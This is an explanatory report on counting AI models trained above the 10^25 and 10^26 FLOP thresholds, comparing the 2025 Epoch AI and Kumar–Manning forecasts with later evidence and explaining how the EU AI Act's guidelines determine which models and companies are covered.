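Pre-training produces a base model, which a developer may then fine-tune and release in several versions. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists Llama 3.1 405B separately from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, but both come from the same pre-training run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Others can download the model and make their own versions.

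Epoch AI treated all of these as one model because it thought the EU was unlikely to regulate fine-tuned versions separately unless the changes significantly altered the model's risks. The European Commission's one-third rule of thumb is broadly consistent with this. Under that rule, another company would become the provider of a modified Llama 3.1 405B only if it used at least about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, and very few fine-tuning projects come close to that.

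However, the list has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI thought that o1 and o3 were probably built on a frontier model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but couldn't tell whether that model was GPT-4o itself or one that OpenAI had never released. If it was GPT-4o, the same pre-training run appears on the list three times.

Epoch AI used a stricter rule for its forecasts, counting distinct training runs and ignoring later versions of the same base model. For example, it treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made the reasoning model R1 by training V3 further. (Neither is on the list of 33.) Under this rule, the list would shrink to 31 if o1 and o3 both came from GPT-4o. It could shrink a little more if other entries also share a base model, but this is hard to check because developers rarely explain how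 their models are related.

Counting variants separately would have a much larger effect. If every model on the list had one such variant, the total would double to 66 without any additional pre-training runs. Epoch AI acknowledges that its definition may be narrower than that of some policy frameworks, and that some of the variants it excludes could be significant in their own right. When its forecasts are compared with its list, a difference of two or three models may also reflect only a change in the counting rule.

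### Models that public counts miss

Rahman and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might train large models without announcing them, and said they did not know how many companies had done so. They thought it would help to identify the organisations capable of training such models, but did not attempt it. Epoch AI later argued that the largest models at any given time are likely to be publicly known. That seems reasonable for models that companies intend to sell, because they have to publicise them to attract customers. It is less convincing for models that companies build for their own research, like the internal OpenAI model involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

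Even models that become public enter the count late. Developers test and refine a model after its main training run, so a count in June reflects training that finished weeks or months earlier. Epoch AI generally aims to add major models to the database within two weeks of their announcement, using a weekly automated search to help find them. It adds other models only during occasional reviews of the literature.

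Some large models may also be hidden inside commercial products. Rahman and colleagues gave the example of Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, which might have used a model from OpenAI or a custom one. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether such a product contains a new model, let alone how much compute was used to train it. This is probably a bigger problem for counts at 10^23 FLOP than at 10^25, because many more companies can afford to train models at the lower level.

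## The 2025 forecasts and the count since

In spring 2025, when Epoch AI knew of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, two groups forecast how quickly the numbers would grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2028. Epoch AI expected the number above 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, to rise from about 10 at the start of 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

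Nobody seems to have published a full count since mid-2025, so these forecasts have been only partly tested. The evidence so far fits the 10^25 forecast reasonably well. The number of publicly known models above 10^26 is at or below the low end of the forecast, but developers now disclose so little that the true number could be much higher.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Iyngkarran Kumar, of the University of Edinburgh, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, projected how much compute developers would have and worked out how many models it could produce, rather than extrapolating the number of models directly. They expected total compute to strongly constrain the number of models and to be easier to forecast. They took past patterns from 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's dataset of notable models. They left out 2024 because many of that year's smaller models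 were still missing from the dataset.

The method has five steps:

1. Project the total compute for AI. The compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year. A forecast by Romeo Dean for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, put future growth in all AI compute at 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces a growth rate of about 4.1.
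2. Set aside the share that goes into training released models. They assumed 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and to inference, which means running finished models.
3. Estimate the size of the largest training run. In most past years it had used between 10% and 50% of the training compute spent on all models. They allowed for anything from 5% to 50%, with values around 16% in the middle.
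4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the 2017–2023 data, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9% to models in the next factor of ten down, and so on.
5. Fill each size class with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

A rough calculation for 2025 starts with the 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP used in total by known models from 2023. Two years of 4.1-fold growth raises this to about 2.3 × 10^27. If the largest run takes 16% of that total, it uses 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The top size class then spans 3.6 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and 90% of the total compute is enough for 14 or 15 models spread evenly across this class on a logarithmic scale. All of them are above 10^25 FLOP, and about eight are above 10^26. The class below also has 14 or 15 models, about eight of them above 10^25. Together,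 the two classes have about 23 new models above 10^25 FLOP, including about eight above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's full simulation gives medians of 22 and 7.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the largest run's share and the division among sizes. The table gives the median total at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
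|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020 through 2023 and comparing the results with the actual counts at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. All 12 counts fell within the 90% intervals. For 2023, for example, the method gave a median of 22 models above 10^24 FLOP, with an interval of 13 to 44, and the actual count was 19. At 10^25 FLOP, the median and the actual count were both four.

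Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence that the forecast intervals will contain the actual counts, but the test was fairly easy. They had chosen the method's inputs using data from the same years, and in four of the 12 cases both the projection and the actual count were zero. The 2024 result is more convincing because they had not fitted the method to that year's data, although they did set the size of the year's largest run to match GPT-4o. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24.

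The forecast for 2028 depends heavily on a few assumptions. Changing the weights on the two growth rates moves the median at 10^25 from 165 to anywhere between 150 and 195. Making large shares for the biggest run more likely lowers it to 137, because less compute is left for other models. If developers put 70 to 90% of their compute into training, as in an economic model by Epoch AI called GATE, it rises to 221. (The paper prints the same figures for a second, unrelated assumption, apparently by mistake.)

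The forecast changes most when Kumar and Manning give smaller models more of the compute. In their most extreme version, the median for 2028 rises to 359, with an interval from 205 to 637. They tried this because the notable dataset undercounts models far below the frontier, and by 2028 many of those models would be above 10^25 FLOP. Their main intervals don't include this source of error, so if compute grows as they expected, the forecast of 165 is more likely to be too low than too high.

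### Why a fixed threshold catches more models each year

The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow faster each year even if developers never release more models per year. Suppose they release ten every year. The second-largest uses half as much training compute as the largest, the third-largest uses a quarter as much, and so on. Each model uses four times as much as the model of the same rank the year before.

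| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | Total above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 × 10^25 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 9.6 × 10^26 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 9 | 25 |

Because compute quadruples each year, two more of the year's ten models exceed the threshold than the year before. The total grows by more each year, but its percentage growth slows, from quadrupling in the second year to growing by about half in the fifth. From the sixth year on, all ten of each year's models exceed the threshold, so the total rises by ten a year unless developers release more models.

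Kumar and Manning's forecast follows the same pattern. The median number of new models above 10^25 is 22 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, while the total nearly doubles in 2025 and grows by 41% in 2028. In the example, four models are within a factor of ten of the largest every year, which is why forecasts for frontier-connected thresholds (those set relative to the largest training run so far) are much flatter.

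### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI published its forecast on 30 May 2025, about five weeks after Kumar and Manning's. It started from the largest training run instead of projecting total compute. Three of its six inputs determine that run's size each year: investment in its hardware, computing power per dollar, and the run's length. Investment had been growing about threefold a year. Combined with better chips and slightly longer runs, that growth multiplies the largest run's compute by about 4.6 each year.

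The other three inputs are the total number of notable models released each year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest, and the spread of compute across models since 2010. Epoch AI drew compute values at random from this spread, one for each projected model, and counted those above each threshold.

It varied three of the inputs to produce three scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
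|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative one, companies finish the computing clusters already under construction, but disappointing progress stops investment from growing. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers train models close in size to the largest.

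The range from 61 to 528 runs between two scenarios that Epoch AI describes as plausible extremes and chose partly by judgement, so it is not a probability interval. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts and picked investment figures that roughly matched the average. It also lowered the investment in two scenarios after estimating how much electricity they would require. Even then, training in the aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts by 2030, around seven times what Epoch AI expected to be available for all AI uses. The upper end of the range is therefore much less likely than the middle.

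Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at four high compute thresholds and was wrong by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. Errors of this size are small for a forecast of 235 models but large for a forecast of 10. The test covered only part of the method, because Epoch AI extrapolated the compute trend directly instead of deriving it from investment and hardware.

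The two forecasts are close in the short term. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models at the 10^26 threshold, and Epoch AI's is about 30. For the end of 2027, the figures are 47 and about 80. Kumar and Manning assume that the share of compute going into training would fall in 2027, which probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's forecast is higher even though it counts only distinct training runs.

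The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups used the same database and extrapolated similar trends. Neither group predicted how many companies would be responsible for the models, which Epoch AI listed as a subject for later work. Epoch AI also did not account for companies changing their plans because of regulation, though Kumar and Manning mention this as a reason their own numbers could be too high.

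### The count since mid-2025

Epoch AI's list of 33 models was the same in late November 2026 as in mid-2025, so it is not a current count. Its database page, *AI Models*, described more than 3,500 models of all sizes by July 2026 but gave no total for either threshold. Epoch AI updates the database daily, and anyone can download it and filter it by training compute, but the filter misses models without a numerical compute estimate.

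The table sets the forecasts against the published evidence.

| Date and threshold | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | No figure | 33 by mid-2025 |
| End of 2025, 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | About 10 | Three models with estimates |
| End of 2026, 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | No figure | No newer total |
| End of 2026, 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10 to 80) | At least the same three models |
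| End of 2026, 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | First models around early 2026 | None publicly known by September |

By mid-2025, the count at 10^25 had already reached the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of the year. This was an easy test, since about 30 models were already known when they published. The pace of releases is more informative. Developers announced 11 of the 33 models in the first half of 2025. Another 11 in the second half would have brought the total to 44, one short of the median forecast of 45. The same pace through 2026 would bring the total to 66, which is below the median of 77 but well inside the interval. These totals are extrapolations, but the number of new models would have had to drop sharply for the forecast to fail.

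The three models counted above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4's place in the count is uncertain because Epoch AI thought its training compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also wrote in October that outside analysts put only a few models above this threshold. Three is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch AI's forecast of about 10.

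Epoch AI's conservative scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and Kumar and Manning's interval starts at 12. To match even the lower forecast, developers would have to have trained at least seven such models beyond the three with public estimates. That is quite possible, but no published count confirms it.

The largest known training run barely grew between February 2025 and September 2026. Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. According to a September 2026 summary of Epoch AI's findings, the largest known run was still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, ten times as much as Grok 4. Grok-3 may have been unusually large for its time, which would account for some of the gap.

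Somebody probably trained a larger model in the 14 months after Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a collection of its short analyses, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most capable models in September 2026, and both companies had far more hardware than in mid-2025. "Largest known" may now mean little more than the largest model for which outsiders have enough information to make an estimate.

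### Where the extra compute went

Computing power grew about as fast as the forecasts assumed, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain why they were too high. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, very close to Kumar and Manning's assumption of 4.1-fold growth. Worldwide computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, slightly faster than the 2.25-fold growth in Dean's forecast. The forecasts could instead have been too high because developers used their compute for something other than large training runs.

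Cost is not much of an obstacle either, since the largest developers could afford many training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a 2023-generation chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 25% of its peak speed, a run of that size costs about $225 million, or roughly 2% of that quarter's spending.

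AI companies seem to use most of their compute for things other than training the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs, which produce the released models, took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Research and development took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if the 10% figure still held, final training runs used about 5% of the company's total.

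That is far below the 40% that Kumar and Manning assumed, although the comparison is rough. Denain and Wu measured spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so the share measured in operations is probably higher. The difference also matters less because Kumar and Manning started from the compute that had gone into known models in 2023 and scaled it up. A share that stayed at 5% would produce about the same forecast as one that stayed at 40%. If the share falls, the forecast will be too high.

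There are signs that training compute fell in 2025, at least at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, which follows the initial long training run and includes reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers). OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is about right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was above the EU threshold but below the American one.

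A falling share affects the count at 10^26 much more than the count at 10^25. In the rough calculation for 2025, halving the compute for final training runs cuts the number of new models above 10^26 from eight to four, but the number above 10^25 only from 23 to 18. Most models close to the frontier in 2025 would have stayed above the EU threshold of 10^25 even with half the compute. This could explain why the evidence looks better for the forecast at 10^25 than for the one at 10^26.

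Developers also had reasons to delay much larger training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, argued that companies need experiments to get their algorithms right before committing to a long and expensive run. The article also notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The delay may be temporary, as Epoch AI expected OpenAI to use more training compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5 once it had worked out how to scale up post-training.

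Reinforcement learning also makes the count less reliable. If a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. A tracker with data only on the pre-training would leave the model out. Epoch AI's forecasts also exclude later versions of the same base model, so several generations of products can count as only one model.

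*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute thresholds apply to training and that none imposes duties on inference. A company can improve a model's answers by letting it compute longer on each question, without moving it closer to a threshold. As more compute goes to inference, the number of models above a threshold becomes a poorer guide to how much AI capability developers have added.

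### How falling disclosure affects the test

Outsiders were already struggling to estimate training compute in early 2025. Epoch AI labels four of the 22 models on its list announced before 2025 as "speculative", compared with six of the 11 announced in the first half of 2025. Four of those six have no numerical estimate.

The trend has probably continued. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that developers increasingly withhold the sizes of their models and datasets. Without those numbers, outsiders have to use less reliable estimates.

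This makes Epoch AI's forecast especially hard to test, because Epoch AI extrapolated only from notable models with compute estimates. When a developer stops publishing details, its models can drop out of that group even if it is training more large models than before. A low count in the database could therefore mean that developers trained fewer models above 10^26 or only that they published less about them.

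The AI Index also found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas even Epoch AI's conservative scenario assumed the number would rise by three or four a year. If the fall is real, one of the forecast's main inputs was too high. But counts for recent years are often too low at first, because some models qualify as notable only after attracting enough users or citations. Epoch AI had seen a similar decline in its data since 2021 and attributed most of it to gaps in coverage. Such gaps mostly affect smaller models, so a low total for 2025 may be weak evidence of how many models exceeded 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

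## August 2025: from models counted to companies covered

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Twelve companies had developed the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and seven of them evidently offered at least one of those models in the EU. Both numbers are within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the Code of Practice had assumed. The number of models offered in the EU was above that range, at about 25 of the 33, or about 18 without the doubtful cases.

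Converting the tracker count into a legal count requires applying the Act's rules on what a model is and who is responsible for it. The European Commission explained how it interprets these rules in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so they are the best available guide to what it will count.

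### Placing a model on the EU market

The duties apply only to models placed on the EU market, so the legal count tends to be lower than the tracker count. Epoch AI's list includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when it was listed, and Doubao-pro, which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sold mainly in China. It is not clear that either model was on the EU market in August 2025.

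A developer can be covered even if it has no European customers of its own. Suppose a software company in Singapore sells a translation service in Germany built on GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Under the guidelines, the model is on the EU market and Zhipu is its provider, unless Zhipu has clearly ruled out use in the EU. Outsiders can therefore rarely be sure that a model is not covered.

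The rule can also cover models that trackers miss. Copying a model onto a customer's own servers counts as placing it on the market, as do some internal uses, and both may leave no public trace.

### Video generators and specialised models

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. All 33 models are far above that threshold, so whether each one counts depends on what it can generate.

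The three video generators on the list, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, meet the criterion. The Commission acknowledges that such models usually have a narrower range of uses than language models, but reasons that a model able to produce many kinds of visual output can serve many tasks.

The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks well. Their examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP just to transcribe speech, sharpen images or write music. This exclusion could lower the legal count, but it probably removes no models from the list. The closest candidate for exclusion is Metabrain, which the Saudi oil company Aramco built for industrial use, but it is a large language model.

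OpenAI and Google could still argue that their video generators are not among the most advanced general-purpose models and so pose no systemic risk. It is unclear how the Commission would compare a video generator with a language model. If both companies succeeded, the list would shrink from 33 models to 30, but the number of companies would stay the same because each has other models above the threshold.

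### The compute that counts

The legal compute total for a model is usually higher than a tracker's estimate, because it includes compute used for fine-tuning and private synthetic data. If a developer merges the weights of several models, the compute behind all of them counts. Inflection-2 is right at the threshold, so a small amount of fine-tuning could put it above. The same is true of some of the 22 models that Epoch AI believed were just below the threshold.

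However, developers can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. They can also leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a system's answers during reinforcement learning.

The guidelines also accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A company whose model's true total was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for both Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, could therefore estimate 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith and conclude that the model was below the threshold. The company would still have to document its assumptions and keep monitoring the total. On balance, the compute rules probably raise the legal count, but mainly for models close to the threshold.

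### When a new version is the same model

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, produces another version of the same model. The Commission had already written in its earlier questions and answers that different stages of development do not make different models.

This definition is close to the one in Epoch AI's forecasts but narrower than the one used for the list of 33, which counts o1 and o3 separately even though OpenAI may have built both on GPT-4o. Under this definition, a company can release many products under different names and still be responsible for only one model.

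Combining the versions also adds their compute together, so later training can push a model over the threshold. The guidelines therefore tell providers to track compute throughout a model's life.

### When someone else modifies a model

Modifications by other companies can add to the legal count, but very few meet the one-third rule of thumb. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, a third of the training compute is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what Alibaba used to train Qwen2. The Commission expects few modifiers to meet the criterion now and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

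If the modifier cannot learn or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The modifier of a very large model therefore needs less compute to become a provider if the original developer discloses nothing. In practice, customers can usually fine-tune such a model only through the developer's own service, and the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may determine who counts as the modifier.

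A modifier could also create a systemic-risk model from one below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company trained it further with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than a third of the original compute, the total would be 1.06 × 10^25. On a plain reading of the guidelines, that company would be the provider of a model above the threshold, even though neither company had used 10^25 FLOP alone.

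### Models already on the market

Models already on the EU market have two extra years to comply, until 2 August 2027, and this rule reduces the initial legal count more than any other. Developers had announced all 33 models on the list before August 2025, so the number that had to comply immediately was close to zero.

This transition rule depends on when a model was first offered in the EU, not when its developer announced it. If ByteDance first offered Doubao-pro there in 2026, the model would not get the extra time.

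The later deadline applies to a model throughout its life, so a new release's deadline depends on whether it counts as a version of an older model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, just after the duties began. If OpenAI built it on a new pre-training run, the duties applied at once. If it reused the run behind a model already on sale in the EU, GPT-5 is arguably a version of that older model, with a deadline in 2027. Outsiders don't know enough about how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to tell which deadline applies.

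Providers of older models also don't have to retrain them to correct past actions if this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. They must, however, disclose and justify what they leave uncorrected in their copyright policies and training data summaries.

The transition has much less effect on the number of companies, because a company's duties take effect once it releases one new model. For older models that stay on the market, the transition only postpones the duties, but a developer that withdraws one before August 2027 may never have to bring it into compliance.

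### The 33 models by developer

The table groups the models by developer and does not apply the transition rule. A model counts as evidently offered in the EU if European customers could buy access to it or download it.

| Developer | Models on the list | Evidently offered in the EU | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 8 | o1 and o3 may be versions of GPT-4o; Sora is a video generator |
| Google | 6 | 6 | Newer models had replaced Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 2.0 Pro; Veo 2 and Veo 3 are video generators |
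| Anthropic | 5 | 5 | |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 2 | Based in France |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1 | Available for download |
| Inflection AI | 2 | Doubtful | Inflection-2.5 had replaced Inflection-2 |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | Doubtful | Sold mainly in China, but customers elsewhere may have used it |
| Aramco | 1 | No | Built for industrial use |
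| ByteDance | 1 | No | Sold mainly in China |
| Huawei | 1 | No | No evident European release |
| **Total** | **33** | **25, plus 4 doubtful** | **7 companies, plus 2 doubtful** |

The legal count could be lower than 25. Treating o1 and o3 as versions of GPT-4o leaves 23 models. Also removing the two Gemini models that Google had already replaced leaves 21, and removing the three video generators as well leaves 18. Adding the four doubtful models to the original 25 instead gives 29. The list therefore gives roughly 18 to 29 models, depending on interpretation, although errors in the compute estimates could put the count outside this range in either direction.

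The number of companies hardly changes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 25 models, and all three would remain providers if the Commission dropped several models from each. Only Meta and Nvidia depend on a single entry. There would still be five companies if neither counted, and 12 if every developer on the list did.

Nvidia might have a case for leaving the group. Nemotron-4 340B came out in June 2024, and its training compute is less than twice the threshold. When a provider contests the presumption of systemic risk, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The standard for "most advanced" rises as newer models improve. The provider's duties still apply while the Commission decides.

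A 2025 article in The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, gave Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of affected developers. All five are among the seven companies in the table with an evident EU offering.

### Companies the list may have missed

Epoch AI searched for large models, so its 12 developers are not a complete list of the companies that might be covered. The 22 models it could not rule out included the video generator Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Epoch AI exhaustively checked the releases of seven companies, including Microsoft, which had no model on the list. It did not do this for Amazon, despite Amazon's enormous computing power.

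If each of these three companies had a covered model, the seven with an evident EU offering would become ten. Adding the two doubtful developers would bring the total to 12, and adding Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei would bring it to 15. The estimate reaches the top of the drafters' range only if every uncertain company is added, so the finding that the number of companies was within that range looks fairly safe for August 2025.

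Unreleased models are a bigger problem for the model count than for the company count, because the companies most able to train very large models in private are mostly the ones that already sell them. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model could add one to the number of models covered, but it wouldn't change the number of companies because OpenAI is already a provider.

### New developers since 2025

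The finding is less certain for late 2026, mainly because of new models from China. The blogger scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on a widely used index of model performance, behind one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Moonshot had no model on the 2025 list. *The Dark Pool*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, counts nine Chinese companies that released frontier or near-frontier models in April 2026, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

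If all nine had models above the threshold on the EU market, they and the original seven would make 16 providers, one more than the drafters' upper limit. Amazon and Microsoft could bring the total to 18. This is a rough upper estimate, since the newsletter does not define "near-frontier", and a good benchmark score does not show how much compute went into a model.

Chinese developers tend to have far less computing power than the largest American ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Yet Epoch AI also found that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Some of these Chinese models probably stayed this close with less training compute.

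A very large number of parameters doesn't settle the matter either. China AI Dispatch gives 1 trillion parameters for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4. But if a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model used only 40 billion of its parameters per token, its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 40 × 10^9) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 tokens

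That is about 2.7 times the data Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which is a lot but feasible for a leading developer.

Still, three Chinese companies had passed the threshold by mid-2025, and the cost of a fixed amount of compute tends to fall, so several more have probably passed it since. The market rule is also less likely to exclude them than it was to exclude ByteDance or Huawei, because many Chinese developers now release their models for anyone to download. Uploading a model to a public repository that Europeans can use is one of the Commission's examples of placing it on the EU market. The number of covered companies in late 2026 could plausibly be from about ten to slightly more than 15.

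The Commission could settle the question with a list of systemic-risk models. Article 52 of the AI Act, in the version published by the European Commission, requires it to publish one and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. In September 2026, it declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

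A higher figure from that period covers a broader group of providers than the low estimates do. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the recipients, the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. The number that received the additional questions would be a much better test of the low estimates, but neither source gives it.

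### Who signed the Code of Practice

The list of Code of Practice signatories is the closest thing to an official public list of companies, but it is a poor guide to who is covered. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the Commission announced 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. An early version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 companies plus xAI, while a later version lists 21 plus xAI. Most of the companies missing from the later version are little-known firms such as Accexible and Lawise, which are unlikely ever to have trained a model near 10^25 FLOP.

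xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part of the Code written for systemic-risk models, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. For the other companies, the Commission's page doesn't indicate who signed which chapters. If all of them accepted the safety chapter, it had 22 signatories on the later list. That is well above the drafters' range, even though the same page describes the chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers".

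Companies without systemic-risk models can sign it too. According to the European Commission's answers on the signing process, a company with no plans to develop such a model may still choose the safety chapter if it specifies which of its ordinary models will follow the measures. Future providers can sign before they have a model, and signatories can withdraw at any time. The later list includes the French software company LINAGORA and the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb, neither of which has a model on Epoch AI's list.

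The list of signatories also omits companies that are probably covered. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, and Nvidia is not on the list. TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies had signed by August 2025, and none appears on the later list either. A company that refuses to sign still has duties under the Act. It must find another way to show the AI Office that it complies, and can expect more requests for information.

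Only five companies are on both the later list of signatories and Epoch AI's list of developers: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The other 17 signatories had no known model above the threshold in mid-2025. Two of the seven developers with an evident EU offering had not signed.

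## The EU regulator's workload, August 2025 to December 2026

A regulator can get to know 10 or 15 companies individually, but keeping up with their models takes more work because the AI Act requires a separate notification for each model above 10^25 FLOP. If the number of models grows as Kumar and Manning forecast, the AI Office can expect roughly two to four notifications a month between 2026 and 2028. The office should be able to read these easily, but assessing the models is much harder, and its safety unit had only about 40 people in autumn 2026.

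The European Commission does not appear to have published the number of notifications it has received, so outsiders can't yet compare it with the forecasts.

### One model's route through the AI Office

Suppose that Corvane, the hypothetical American developer, decides on 2 March 2026 to train Birch with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to release the model in the EU on 1 September.

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that the model will. On a plain reading, Corvane knows that Birch will meet the threshold from the day it approves the training run, so its deadline is 16 March, even if training has not started. The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. If Corvane does not notify the Commission but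 the Commission learns about Birch another way, it can still designate Birch as a systemic-risk model.

Corvane can argue that Birch poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. Article 52 treats this as an exception, and the argument has to rest on Birch's specific characteristics. Corvane has to present it with the notification in March, before there is a finished model to test, so it would have to rely on predictions of what Birch will be able to do. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, Birch remains a systemic-risk model.

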